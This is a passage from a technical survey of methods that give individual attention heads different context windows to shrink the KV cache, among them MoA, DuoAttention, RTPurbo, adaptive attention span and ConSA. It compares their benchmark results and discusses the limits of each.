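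The comparison with StreamingLLM probably overstates MoA's advantage. With half of the input in the window, the 70-billion-parameter model should have found roughly half of the keys, but it found almost none, so something other than lost access must have gone wrong. The Vicuna results suggest the same, since StreamingLLM scored 0.16 at 8,000 tokens with a density of 50%, whereas the researchers' own uniform window scored 0.25 with half the memory. The StreamingLLM runs on Vicuna kept four initial tokens and MoA keeps 64, which may account for part of the gap. The claim that MoA improves retrieval by up to 7.1 times relies on this weak baseline. The increase from 0.25 to 0.95 in the previous table is the better measure of what uneven windows achieve because it does not depend on the StreamingLLM result.

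Uneven windows did not slow the model down. On a test with 12,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, Vicuna-7B with MoA generated 257 tokens per second on one graphics card, compared with 232 for StreamingLLM, 146 for vLLM (a widely used, heavily optimised program for serving models with full attention) and 33 for a basic full-attention setup. Much of the gain over the basic setup came from keeping the cache at a constant size, so that the software did not have to allocate new memory for each token. The speedup of 1.7 to 1.9 times over vLLM is therefore the fairer figure. Total memory fell by less than half, from 76.3 to 53.5 GB, because the model's weights also take up space.

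### Which text to profile on

MoA measures damage on sample documents, called calibration data, and its results depend heavily on which documents are used. The researchers built plans for Vicuna-7B from different samples, all at 25% density and a length of about 8,000 tokens.

| Calibration text | Tokens that count towards the loss | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, a general text collection | All | 0.25 | 4.95 |
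| News articles with human-written summaries | All | 0.27 | 4.62 |
| News articles with human-written summaries | Summary only | 0.87 | 3.97 |
| News articles with summaries by the model itself | Summary only | 0.95 | 3.96 |

A plan based on ordinary text was no better than a uniform window. The search had the same choice of windows and the same memory limit in every row, so the difference came from the data alone. A head that fetches a distant fact only occasionally has little effect on perplexity or on a loss averaged over all the words of ordinary text, so the method treats its long window as unnecessary.

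News summaries fix this because each word of a summary may depend on any part of several articles. But they help only if the loss excludes the articles. Including every token in the loss left accuracy at 0.27, while including only the summary tokens raised it to 0.87.

The last improvement was to have the model write the summaries. A human might answer a question with "Blue" where the model would begin "The blue color". Measuring the damage to "Blue" shows which heads the model needs to imitate the human, and these differ from the heads it needs to keep producing its own answer.

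The choice of profiling dataset matters less when memory is plentiful. At a density of 50%, on LongBench inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, Vicuna-7B averaged 37.6 with full attention and 35.4 with a plan based on RedPajama. Plans based on three long-document datasets, which cover scientific papers, news and question classification, averaged between 36.1 and 36.8.

In MoA's plans, nearly all heads in the first few layers kept long windows. In the final layers, most heads had short windows and a few had very long ones. Choosing windows separately for each head saves the most in these final layers. Heads whose attention depended mainly on position, such as those that always attend to the previous token, tended to get shorter windows.

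### Training gates to sort the heads

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts heads into two groups instead of giving each head its own window. A head is a retrieval head if restricting it to recent tokens and attention sinks significantly changes the model's output, and a streaming head otherwise. The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues instead counts how often a head attends to the token that the model is copying.

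To apply the definition to all heads at once, the researchers give each KV head a gate *g* between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of its output:

$$\text{output} = g \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-g)\cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

1. Every gate starts at 1, so the model behaves normally. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout.
2. The researchers hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text and have the model recall them at the end.
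3. They compare the model's final internal vectors on the passkey tokens with those of the intact model. The squared difference is the first part of the loss.
4. The second part is 0.05 times the sum of the gates.
5. After 2,000 training steps, they rank the gates. Heads above a chosen cut-off get full attention and the others get streaming attention.

The penalty on the sum pushes every gate down with the same constant force. A gate stays open only if closing it a little further would raise the loss on the passkey tokens by more than it lowers the penalty. Because the gates are optimized together, this procedure can handle redundancy better than MoA, which sums separate estimates. If two heads copy the same text and one gate closes, closing the other gate then raises the loss more. The drawback is the last step, which turns intermediate gate values into yes-or-no decisions that were never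 tested during training.

In the long-context tests, each streaming head cached the first 64 tokens and the last 256, and each retrieval head cached every token. For the 32-layer model with 8 KV heads per layer in the earlier example, the cache for 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB with full attention. If half of the KV heads are retrieval heads, they take 8 GiB and the streaming heads add only 20 MiB, so total memory depends almost entirely on the share of retrieval heads.

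Xiao and colleagues set that share at 25% for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 KV heads per layer, and at 50% for Llama 3 8B, which has eight. Models with grouped-query attention gain less, because a group's whole cache must be kept if even one of its heads is a retrieval head.

The two models, in versions adapted to long inputs, scored as follows on LongBench. Each restricted method had the same cache budget.

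| Model and task | Full attention | StreamingLLM | DuoAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (50%), average of 21 tasks | 40.08 | 32.26 | 40.21 |
| Llama 2 7B (25%), average of 21 tasks | 37.52 | 27.80 | 34.49 |
| – TriviaQA | 86.21 | 85.24 | 86.15 |
| – English passage retrieval | 50.92 | 19.08 | 47.25 |
| – English question answering on one document | 33.95 | 16.69 | 25.49 |
| – Questions about scientific papers | 33.23 | 17.68 | 26.59 |
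| – Summaries of chat conversations | 42.10 | 37.43 | 33.10 |

With half of the heads intact, the average score did not fall. With a quarter intact, it fell by 8%. Scores for finding the right passage barely changed, but scores for answering questions about a single document fell by a quarter, and scores for summarising conversations were lower than with a uniform window. The gates were trained only on finding and repeating strings, so a head's usefulness for summarising or interpreting would not have kept its gate open.

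On needle-in-a-haystack tests with inputs of up to about a million tokens, Llama 3 8B performed about as well with DuoAttention as with full attention. Generation used up to 2.55 times less memory for Llama 2 and 1.67 times less for Llama 3, and ran up to 2.18 and 1.50 times faster. With the cache also stored in 4-bit numbers, 3.3 million tokens fit on one 80 GB card, 6.4 times as many as with full attention. Most of that gain came from the 4-bit storage, since going from 16 bits to 4 can shrink the cache fourfold, while streaming half of the heads can at most halve it.

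The tests may understate how much the streaming heads matter. The software reads a prompt in chunks and trims the streaming heads' cache after each one, but within a chunk every head has full attention. In the long-context tests a chunk was 32,000 tokens, so for shorter prompts the restriction applied only to the answer and to the last 50 tokens of the prompt, which the researchers processed as if the model were writing them. While the model read the rest of the prompt, the streaming heads could still gather distant information and store it in the vectors of later tokens. MoA restricts its heads during reading as well.

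Like MoA, the method depends on its calibration data. When Xiao and colleagues trained the gates of Mistral 7B to preserve predictions on every token of natural text, the model found hidden passkeys much less often than when they used the synthetic task. Sorting heads by their attention weights on the synthetic task also did worse than training gates on it. But both comparisons used another passkey task as the test, which favoured gates trained on passkeys.

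### Brief training after the split

MoA and DuoAttention don't change the model's weights, while RTPurbo, a method from May 2026, adds a short round of training. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) start by placing the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measuring how much attention weight each head sends from the second copy to the first. In Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model for programming, they keep the 210 highest-scoring of 1,536 heads as retrieval heads, a share they round to 15%. The scores hardly changed from one document to another, so a single document was enough to sort the heads.

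The other 85% of heads get a window of 8,192 tokens plus four sinks, during both prompt processing and generation. Retrieval heads keep the full cache but use only part of it during generation. For each new token, a small learned filter compares queries and keys shortened to 16 dimensions and picks the smallest set of tokens predicted to hold 90% of the head's attention weight. The head then computes exact attention over that set.

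Training has two stages of about 600 steps each. The first trains only the filters, about 840,000 parameters, to reproduce each retrieval head's original attention. The second adjusts the model's weights at a very low learning rate so that its ten most likely next tokens, and their probabilities, match those of the original model. Because the target is the model's earlier behaviour, the researchers do not need to balance a mixture of training data to avoid harming other skills.

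The table compares RTPurbo with a variant that always reads 4,096 tokens per retrieval head, and with RazorAttention, an earlier method that splits the heads similarly but without training. The last column shows results on a 30-problem mathematics competition, on which Zhou and colleagues tested a related reasoning model.

| Attention | LongBench | RULER, 32,000 tokens | RULER, 64,000 tokens | AIME 2025 |
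|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.80 | 89.65 | 86.23 | 86.67 |
| RazorAttention, same 15% of heads | 52.98 | 88.69 | 85.11 | – |
| RTPurbo with fixed 4,096 tokens | 53.30 | 84.36 | 70.53 | 80.00 |
| RTPurbo | 54.24 | 90.0 | 85.49 | 86.67 |

RazorAttention scores within about one point of full attention, so splitting the heads is enough to preserve most of the performance. Training and the filter together add 0.4 to 1.3 points. Their main benefit is speed, because reading a few thousand tokens takes less time than reading the whole cache. Attention in a single layer ran 2.8 to 9.4 times faster during prompt processing and 1.5 to 2.0 times faster during generation, with the largest gains at a million tokens.

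A fixed number of tokens per head fails because retrieval heads differ so much in how many they need. On a 64,000-token input, one head needed 21 tokens to cover 90% of its attention weight and another needed 24,621. Both heads are global, so they show the same distinction between span and number of tokens that ProxyAttn found.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of retrieval heads. Raising it from 15% to 30% brought no improvement. Lowering it to 10% slightly reduced the score on a RULER task with several needles (98.8 to 97.4), but scores fell much more on hard mathematics questions (88.2 to 79.3) and computer science questions (76.8 to 70.2). Those questions have fewer than 300 tokens, but the model writes around 10,000 tokens of reasoning on this benchmark, enough to push the question out of the 8,192-token window. The heads ranked between 10% and 15% were apparently more important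 for reasoning than for finding needles.

Almost all retrieval heads were in the second half of the model, whereas MoA gave its longest windows to the first few layers. The two results come from different models and measurements. A copying score finds heads that visibly copy repeated text. MoA's estimate also counts early heads whose changed output would disturb every later layer, even if they copy nothing. Zhou and colleagues trained their model after restricting it, so its later layers had a chance to adapt to such disturbances.

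The method saves less memory than one might expect from the 85% figure, because local heads can share a KV head with a retrieval head. Zhou and colleagues also note that the retrieval heads still use full attention over the whole prompt, that the split may work less well in models whose heads specialise less, and that nearly all the evidence comes from the Qwen3 family.

### One budget for all heads in a diffusion model

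The same question arises in a different form for diffusion language models. Their tokens change from step to step, so they cannot simply reuse cached keys and values, which adds computation at every step. Any saving in computation comes from reading less of the text, and recent tokens have no special status because each token attends in both directions.

*Step-dLLM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distributes a shared budget of blocks across the heads. It divides the text into blocks of 16 tokens. For each block that needs updating, every head scores every other block by the largest match between any query in the first and any key in the second. The method ranks the scores from all heads together and selects the highest. A head with many strong matches therefore gets more blocks than a head with few, though every head gets at least one. A typical uniform scheme would give every head the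 same number. The model computes full attention at regular intervals to refresh the selection, and in between it attends only to the selected blocks.

To separate the effects of the two changes, the shared budget and the refresh, the researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The model solves 81.0% of the problems with full attention. Sparsity is the share of blocks that the heads skip.

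| Selection of blocks | 50% sparsity | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refreshed, equal budgets | 80.6 | 53.7 | 29.6 | 9.5 |
| Never refreshed, shared budget | 77.5 | 57.8 | 35.2 | 16.8 |
| Refreshed five times, equal budgets | 81.0 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 6.3 |
| Refreshed five times, shared budget | 81.7 | 77.6 | 61.8 | 18.8 |

Sharing the budget helps when it is tight but hardly matters when half of the blocks remain. The largest effect, 18 points at 90% sparsity, appears only when sharing is combined with the refresh. On a second mathematics benchmark, without the refresh, the shared budget did slightly worse than equal budgets at 90% sparsity, so its advantage is less consistent than that of uneven windows in the MoA experiments.

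Part of the reason may be that Zeng and colleagues compare raw scores across heads, before the softmax. They acknowledge that these scores can have different scales in different heads. Adding 5 to all of one head's scores would not change its attention weights, but it would give that head more blocks. Because every head gets at least one block, the shared budget can also exceed its nominal size, which gives it a small advantage over equal budgets at the highest sparsity.

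On problems of about 1,000 tokens, 95% sparsity leaves each head an average of three blocks, or 48 tokens. No way of dividing these blocks among the heads restored the model's performance.

### Easy tests, old models and small budgets

All of these methods get their best results on retrieval, and several of them also choose their heads by retrieval ability. DuoAttention trains its gates on passkeys, and RTPurbo scores heads by how much they attend to a repeated passage, so needle tests measure the same ability that the selection protected. Step-dLLM chooses blocks by their strongest single match, which also suits finding a needle. At 95% sparsity, LLaDA-1.5 still scored 96.8% on needle tests, while its score on word problems fell from 81% to 19%. RTPurbo with 10% of heads showed a milder version of the same pattern.

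The methods differ less on broad benchmarks than on retrieval tests. On Llama 3 8B at 16,000 tokens, a uniform window covering half of the input cut retrieval accuracy by 46% and the LongBench score by 13%. Uneven windows recovered most of both losses, so they also help on ordinary tasks, though less than on retrieval.

The choice of models is also a concern. MoA's evidence comes from Vicuna and Llama 3, and DuoAttention's from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023 or 2024. Ma and Okazaki's comparison suggests that retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in Llama 3.1 than in Qwen3-8B, which would make Llama models unusually easy to split into local and global heads. RTPurbo is evidence that the approach also works elsewhere, since keeping 15% of heads global was enough in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But when Ghaddar and colleagues restricted three quarters of the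 heads in a smaller Qwen3 model to 1,024 tokens, without any training, needle scores dropped from 99 to 65. RTPurbo's windows are eight times as long and its model had some training to adapt, so both results can be right.

The most serious limitation is at small budgets. MoA reports that its method does not perform well at extremely low density, and proposes adapting the windows to each input to address this. Low density matters most for long inputs, which use the most memory. On 131,072 tokens, a uniform window of 4,096 tokens has a density of about 3%. DuoAttention's setting for Llama 3 has a density of 50%, and RTPurbo's, counted by query head, is about 20%. In the experiments, uneven windows beat uniform ones at densities of 25% and 50%, but it remains unclear whether any division of the budget among the heads of an already trained model would keep distant facts within reach at 3%.

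## Models that learn each head's span in training

MoA, DuoAttention and RTPurbo assign windows to a model that has already learned to use full attention. A model can also learn its windows while it learns everything else, so the rest of the network adapts to each restriction as it forms. Training makes many tiny adjustments, but the edge of a hard window moves only in whole tokens, so its length cannot be learned this way. Researchers have therefore used windows with soft edges, or on/off switches that can be partly on during training.

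### A learned focus in translation models

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Localness for Self-Attention Networks*, wanted better translations, not a smaller memory. They argued that a head that averages over a whole sentence gives too little weight to neighbouring words. If a head matches "Bush" to "held", for example, it should also attend to "a talk", so that the model treats "held a talk" as a phrase. They added a penalty to each score that grows with the squared distance from a centre:

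$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - \frac{(j-P_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{D_i}{2}$$

Here $P_i$ is the centre and $D_i$ is the window size. A small network computes both from the query, with separate parameters for each head, so a head can move and resize its window from word to word. With *D* = 10, a word five places from the centre gets 61% of the weight an equally good match at the centre would get. This falls to 14% at ten places and 1% at fifteen.

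On a Chinese–English validation set, an ordinary model scored 22.59 BLEU. Adding the bias to the encoder with *D* fixed at 10 raised this to 23.07, and having the model predict the size for each query raised it to 23.13. Most of the gain therefore came from favouring some neighbourhood rather than from adjusting its width. The bias helped most in the lowest three encoder layers, and applying it only there gave 23.29. On English–German, the flexible window scored 0.23 points higher than the fixed one.

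The bias added 0.70 points to a model with eight heads per layer but only 0.13 to a model with one large head. A single head that narrows its focus loses the rest of the sentence, but with eight heads, some can still attend broadly.

To compare the heads, Yang and colleagues also trained a variant in which each head learned one window size, up to 50 words, for all sentences. In the middle layers, some heads settled on wide windows and others on narrow ones. Windows generally widened in higher layers, but the first layer also had wide ones. The researchers' explanation is that word vectors entering the first layer contain no context, so its heads have to gather it from the whole sentence. Training did not penalize wide windows, so a head could keep one even if it had little use for distant words. The learned widths therefore do not show how much context each head needed.

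### Charging for span

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, added such a cost. Each head has one learned number, *z*, that sets how far back it can attend. A mask gives full strength to tokens up to *z* places back and then falls to zero in a straight line over the next *R* places:

$$m_z(x) = \min\left[\max\left[\frac{R+z-x}{R},\,0\right],\,1\right]$$

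where *x* is the distance to the token. The researchers set *R* to 32. For a head with *z* = 100, the mask has these values:

| Distance back | Mask |
|---|---|
| 100 or less | 1 |
| 108 | 0.75 |
| 116 | 0.5 |
| 124 | 0.25 |
| 132 or more | 0 |

The mask multiplies each token's exponentiated score before the weights are scaled to sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{m_z(i-j)\,\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_t m_z(i-t)\,\exp(s_{it})}$$

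A token 116 places back thus counts half as much as it otherwise would, and a token 132 places back does not count, so the head can skip it.

The slope makes *z* trainable. Raising *z* by one adds 1/32 to the mask of every token on the slope and leaves the others unchanged. If the tokens on the slope help the prediction, training lengthens the span. Because tokens beyond the slope have no effect on *z*, a head with a span of 100 gets no signal about a useful token 3,000 places back. Its span can reach that token only by growing through the text in between.

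The training loss includes a charge for the total span:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{sum of all spans } z}{M}$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual prediction loss on the text, *M* is the number of heads in one layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty on span length. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and eight heads per layer, extending one head's span by 1,000 positions adds 0.00025 to the loss. The penalty pushes every span down with the same constant force, as DuoAttention's penalty later did to its gates, but here the model's weights are trained along with the spans.

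The learned spans depend on this penalty as well as on the text. When the researchers raised the maximum span to 8,192, no span grew beyond about 4,000 until they cut λ to a quarter of its usual value.

The models trained on text8 and enwik8, two collections of 100 million characters each. They read one character at a time, so dependencies span many positions. The small model had 12 layers and the large one 24, with eight heads in each layer. Training used blocks of 512 characters, and stored vectors gave the models access to earlier text. Every *z* started at zero, so every head initially reached only the 32 characters of the slope.

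### The spans that emerged

With a limit of 8,192 characters, the average span was 314 in the small model and 245 in the large model. The small model's 96 heads together had less span than four heads reading the full limit. Its average span was 3.8% of the limit, far below the 25% and 50% cache densities at which MoA and DuoAttention were successful.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the span of every head in a small model with a span limit of 4,096 characters. All the heads in the lowest five layers ended training at the minimum of 32 characters, while a few in the upper layers had spans of several thousand. Spans tended to lengthen with depth, though not steadily. Since all heads started with the same span and were subject to the same penalty on span length, these differences arose in training.

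Thirty-two characters is about six English words, so the lowest layers were probably combining characters into words and short phrases. A model that takes whole words or word pieces as input needs to do less of this, so its lowest layers may be harder to limit to short spans.

The memory saved is smaller than the low average span suggests. In this design, all the heads in a layer read the same stored vectors, so the longest span in the layer determines how many the software must keep. If seven heads have a span of 32 and the eighth has 4,000, the layer still stores about 4,000 vectors. The five lowest layers avoid nearly all of this storage, but one head with a long span can cancel the savings in an upper layer. A cache with separate keys and values for each KV head can avoid this by dropping old entries head by head.

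### Fixed and adaptive spans compared

The best evidence for learned spans comes from small models that differed only in whether the span was fixed or learned. Both kinds improved as the maximum span increased, but the learned-span models improved more. At large maximum spans, they also needed up to 70% fewer operations to predict a character. Attention accounts for 82% of all operations in a fixed-span model with a maximum span of 8,192, so most of that model's computation is in the part that shorter spans reduce.

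The comparison has no fixed-span model at the longest limit, 8,192 characters, because it did not fit in memory. The longest fixed span that fitted without splitting the batches was 2,048, and that model took about 550 milliseconds to train on a batch. The adaptive model with a limit of 8,192 took about the same time.

The models in this comparison had the same maximum span, but their average spans differed. A direct test of uneven windows would need a model that gives all 96 heads a span of 314, which the study does not include. The indirect evidence is that the fixed-span models became worse as their limit fell, while the adaptive models kept the benefit of a long limit with a short average span.

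Comparisons with models from other papers are weaker. The table shows results on text8 in bits per character, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct character. Lower is better. T12 and T64 come from Al-Rfou and colleagues, and Transformer-XL from Dai and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Average span | Operations per prediction | Bits per character |
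|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12, 12 layers | 44 million | 512 | 22 billion | 1.18 |
| Adaptive, 12 layers | 38 million | 314 | 42 million | 1.11 |
| T64, 64 layers | 235 million | 512 | 120 billion | 1.13 |
| Transformer-XL, 24 layers | 277 million | 3,800 | 438 million | 1.08 |
| Adaptive, 24 layers | 209 million | 245 | 179 million | 1.07 |

The adaptive model used about 520 times fewer operations than T12, which is close to T12's context length of 512. This suggests that T12 recomputed its whole context for every character while the adaptive model reused stored vectors, in which case the learned spans explain little of the difference. Transformer-XL also stores earlier vectors, so it is a closer match. It scored almost the same as the adaptive model with 2.4 times as many operations, but it also had a third more parameters, so the savings can't be credited to the spans alone.

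Bits per character has the same weakness as perplexity, and the researchers did not test whether the few heads with long spans could retrieve a particular fact.

### Spans that change with the input

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested a version in which each head's span varies from character to character. They computed *z* from the character's vector **x** as $S\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$, where *S* is the limit, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and **v** and *b* are learned. Spans grew at the beginnings of words and inside compounds, such as before the "l" in "overlook", where the next character is hard to guess. Accuracy did not improve, though. With a limit of 1,024, both versions scored 1.08 bits per character on the development set, and the average span was 149 with varying spans and 123 with fixed ones.

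Spans that change from one character to the next also save less memory. A later character may need a long span, so the software has to keep old entries even while no head is reading them. Chen and colleagues make this objection to SwiAttn, a 2026 method that sends each token to either full or windowed attention.

*Elastic Attention* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for adapting at test time. Attending to less of the text hurts performance more on some tasks than on others, so a fixed ratio of sparse to full attention cannot suit them all. The method lets the model adjust the ratio while it runs.

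### Fixing the share of windowed heads

In ConSA (June 2026), Chen and colleagues replaced the adjustable span with an on/off choice for each KV head, between full attention and a window of 512 tokens. They also started from pretrained language models instead of training from scratch. As with DuoAttention's gates, a number between 0 and 1 mixes the two outputs, with 1 for full attention and 0 for the window. This mask should end up at exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values in between. The researchers solve this by drawing the mask at random during training:

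1. Each KV head has a learned number α. The software combines it with random noise to get a value *s* between 0 and 1. A higher α makes a higher *s* more likely.
2. It stretches the range of *s* to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off anything outside 0 to 1. A draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, which means full attention. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, which means a window. A draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and mixes the two equally.
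3. Training adjusts α together with the model's own weights. As α moves away from zero in either direction, nearly all draws give the same answer.
4. At the end, heads with α above zero get full attention and the others get the window.

Every α starts at 5, so almost all heads begin with full attention.

A second mechanism fixes the share of windowed heads. If ρ is the target share and $\hat\rho$ the expected share under the current masks, training minimises

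$$L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(\hat\rho - \rho) + \phi(\hat\rho - \rho)^2$$

over the weights and the αs, while it raises λ and φ in the direction that increases the same expression. If too few heads have windows, λ drifts below zero, and each additional windowed head then lowers the total. If too many have windows, λ drifts upwards and the pressure reverses. The 2019 method set a price for span and accepted whatever total came out, whereas ConSA sets the quantity and lets the price adjust. In every run, the share first overshot the target and then settled on it within 1,000 training steps.

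Those steps used about 1 billion tokens. The researchers then fixed the masks and trained for another 100 billion tokens so the weights could adapt. All the models they compared started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same amount of data. The models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, each have 28 layers with eight KV heads.

### Heads, layers and hand-made patterns

The main test gave half of the KV heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model a window. Chen and colleagues trained three learned versions:

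- **Head-wise, per layer:** exactly half of the heads in every layer have a window.
- **Head-wise, global:** half of all heads have a window, and layers can differ.
- **Layer-wise:** all heads in a layer share one choice, and half of the layers have windows.

They compared these with hand-made patterns at the head and layer levels. The hand-made layer pattern alternates windowed and full-attention layers, similar to the interleaved layers of several released models.

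The per-layer version averaged 49.06 over eleven English and Chinese benchmarks, compared with 48.13 for the global version and 47.83 for full attention. The hand-made head pattern scored 3.7% below the per-layer version, or about 47.3. Learned layer choices beat alternating layers by 2.8%. The table gives scores on six of the benchmarks, covering academic knowledge (MMLU), logical reasoning (LogiQA) and common sense, with their average.

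| Attention | MMLU | LogiQA, English | LogiQA, Chinese | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | SocialIQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 45.51 | 34.31 | 33.23 | 50.04 | 56.91 | 54.86 | 45.81 |
| Learned, head-wise, per layer | 45.76 | 36.92 | 34.92 | 52.09 | 61.32 | 53.94 | 47.49 |
| Learned, head-wise, global | 45.55 | 35.08 | 33.08 | 51.27 | 57.78 | 54.40 | 46.19 |
| Hand-made, head-wise | 45.15 | 34.62 | 32.46 | 49.22 | 58.76 | 53.28 | 45.58 |
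| Learned, layer-wise | 45.45 | 32.92 | 31.54 | 52.99 | 56.47 | 53.89 | 45.54 |
| Hand-made, layer-wise | 44.03 | 31.71 | 31.02 | 51.43 | 56.12 | 52.30 | 44.44 |

On these six tests, the hand-made head pattern did as well as the learned layer pattern, so dividing the windows by head instead of by layer helped about as much as learning where to put them. This agrees with the MoA results, in which nearly all the gain came from letting heads in one layer differ. Tan and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers tend to have similar functions, while heads within a layer differ. They note that most openly available hybrid models still choose attention types by layer.

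The gains are small, and some may be noise. The researchers averaged over several evaluation runs, but this does not remove the variation between training runs. A third of the best version's lead over full attention comes from PIQA, a two-choice test on which full attention scored 57% and guessing would score 50%.

To test the constraint, Chen and colleagues replaced it in the 0.6-billion-parameter model with gates similar to DuoAttention's, then ranked the gates to assign windows to 25%, 50% or 75% of the layers. ConSA reached a lower loss each time, and its lead grew as more layers were given windows. The gates had ended up at nearly the same value in every layer, so ranking them was close to arbitrary. The test doesn't show how DuoAttention itself would perform, because DuoAttention trains its gates on hidden passkeys. These gates were trained on ordinary text, which also gave poor plans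 in the MoA experiments.

ConSA learns its masks from ordinary text too, so it has little reason to protect a head that only occasionally fetches a distant fact.

### Windows at the bottom, full attention in the middle

When ConSA could choose freely among layers, it put windows in the bottom layers and grouped full attention in the middle. The first layer had a window in every configuration. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, when a quarter of the layers had windows, these included the lowest three and the last. With windows in three quarters of the layers, full attention remained in two small clusters, one below the middle of the network and one higher up. The global head-wise version showed a similar pattern, with the largest shares of windowed heads in the bottom and top layers.

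The best-scoring version could not follow this pattern because it had to restrict half of the heads in every layer. The global version could follow it but scored worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search, since one constraint over all 224 heads is harder to satisfy than 28 separate constraints over eight heads each, and the global version did converge more slowly. The search therefore produces this pattern when it can distribute restricted heads freely across layers, but the results do not establish that the pattern is the best arrangement.

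The 2019 character models also had short spans in their bottom layers, while MoA, which never changes the weights, kept long windows there. As with RTPurbo, the difference probably comes from training, since ConSA's later layers had 100 billion tokens to adapt.

To see how the windows related to the heads' original behaviour, the researchers gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model inputs of up to 1,500 tokens before it had any windows. They recorded where the last token attended, averaged over the heads of a layer.

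| Layer, counting from 0 | Attention before any restriction | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread almost evenly over the input | Always a window |
| 4 | Mostly even, slightly higher for the last few hundred tokens | Always a window |
| 16 and 22 | Strong peaks across a wide range | Always full attention |
| 25 | A few distant peaks | Full attention until half the layers had windows |
| 27 | Concentrated on the last tokens | Always a window |

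ConSA always restricted layer 1, which is surprising because the layer is global by simple measures of span. If its attention were perfectly even over 1,500 tokens, a 512-token window would hold only 34% of the weight, and the average distance would be about 750 tokens.

One likely reason is that a head that averages evenly doesn't pick out particular tokens. Averaging over the last 512 tokens gives a result similar to averaging over all 1,500, because both mostly reflect the general character of the text. But a head that picks out one name in 1,500 tokens can't retrieve it if it is outside the window. The researchers' comparison across tasks supports this explanation. The attention of layer 1 hardly changed between answering questions about a story, combining facts from several documents, finding a passage and summarising a report. In layers 16 and 22, the attention peaks were more spread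 out when the evidence was. The wide first-layer windows in the 2018 translation models may have been just as unnecessary, although those models attended in both directions.

Layer averages hide differences between heads. In layer 27, most heads spread their attention evenly or kept it local, but a few had distant peaks that a window would cut off. In layer 9, where the layer-wise version kept full attention, some heads spread their weight evenly and gained little from the full span. The head-wise versions can treat such heads separately, which is consistent with their better scores.

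### Benchmarks that fit inside the window

ConSA's best version scored higher than full attention while reading less, but the benchmarks do not show that half of the heads can lose distant access without harm. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the test inputs fit inside the 512-token window. On those inputs, a windowed head reads exactly what it would read with full attention, so any difference in scores must come from training. They suggest that windows act as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a model from learning unhelpful patterns, by encouraging more focused attention.

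The exception was a pair of Chinese writing tasks, summarising scientific papers and writing stories, in which the model needs text from beyond the window. Full attention scored 39.38 on these, the global version 37.88 and the per-layer version 36.89. The per-layer version, which had the best average, lost the most, about 6%. The global version, which could keep more full attention in the layers that seemed to need it, lost less. This is only one score from two tasks, but it is the part of the evaluation that bears on long spans. None of the eleven benchmarks tests retrieval from a long document.

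The saving is also modest. With half of the heads on full attention and half on a 512-token window, the density for an 8,192-token input is 53%. ConSA reduced the computation per training step by 10.6% in the larger model and 15.9% in the smaller one.

### Uneven windows without learning

In *Asymmetric Attention Heads*, Zhao (2026) gave heads windows of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens while training a model from scratch on 4,096-token inputs. The method groups heads by statistics of their recent activity, and a small scoring network assigns a window to each group. The scoring network keeps its random initial weights throughout training, so the window choices are not learned, unlike the spans in the 2019 models.

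After 10,000 training steps, the best uneven version had a validation loss of 6.537, against 6.567 for full attention. These losses are very high, equivalent to perplexities of about 690 and 710, so the models had barely begun to learn. Zhao also used a single random seed. All the uneven versions ran more slowly than full attention, and hardware measurements showed no reduction in computation.

A shorter test of 3,000 steps included simpler controls:

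| Windows | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full attention for every head | 7.3226 |
| Best uneven version | 7.2775 |
| Another uneven version, with frozen groups | 7.2920 |
| Uneven windows, heads grouped at random | 7.2831 |
| 1,024 tokens for every head | 7.2834 |

The uniform window of 1,024 tokens achieved 87% of the best version's improvement over full attention and did better than the other uneven version. Random groups did equally well. Shuffling the chosen windows among the heads made the results worse, so a stable assignment may matter. However, Zhao concludes that the controls do not show that the adaptive grouping caused the gain.

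The most likely explanation is that a model this early in training is still learning from nearby text, as in the training runs by Scheibner and colleagues, where predictions from short contexts improved first. At that stage, any window removes distractions and does little harm. Part of ConSA's lead over full attention may also come simply from training with windows. But its hand-made head pattern had the same number of windows and did slightly worse than full attention, so the choice of heads probably mattered too.

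## Models trained with different windows fixed in advance

A designer can also choose the windows before training and keep them fixed, which requires no span penalty, gates or search. The heads in a layer are interchangeable at that point because their weights are still random, so only the mix of windows in the layer matters. Training then adapts each head to its window.

### Windows that double

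Multi-Scale Window Attention, which Xu and colleagues published in January 2025, starts from a base window *w*. It sorts the heads of a layer into four equal groups with windows of *w*/4, *w*/2, *w* and 2*w*. The average window is then

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{w}{4}+\frac{w}{2}+w+2w\right)=\frac{15}{16}\,w$$

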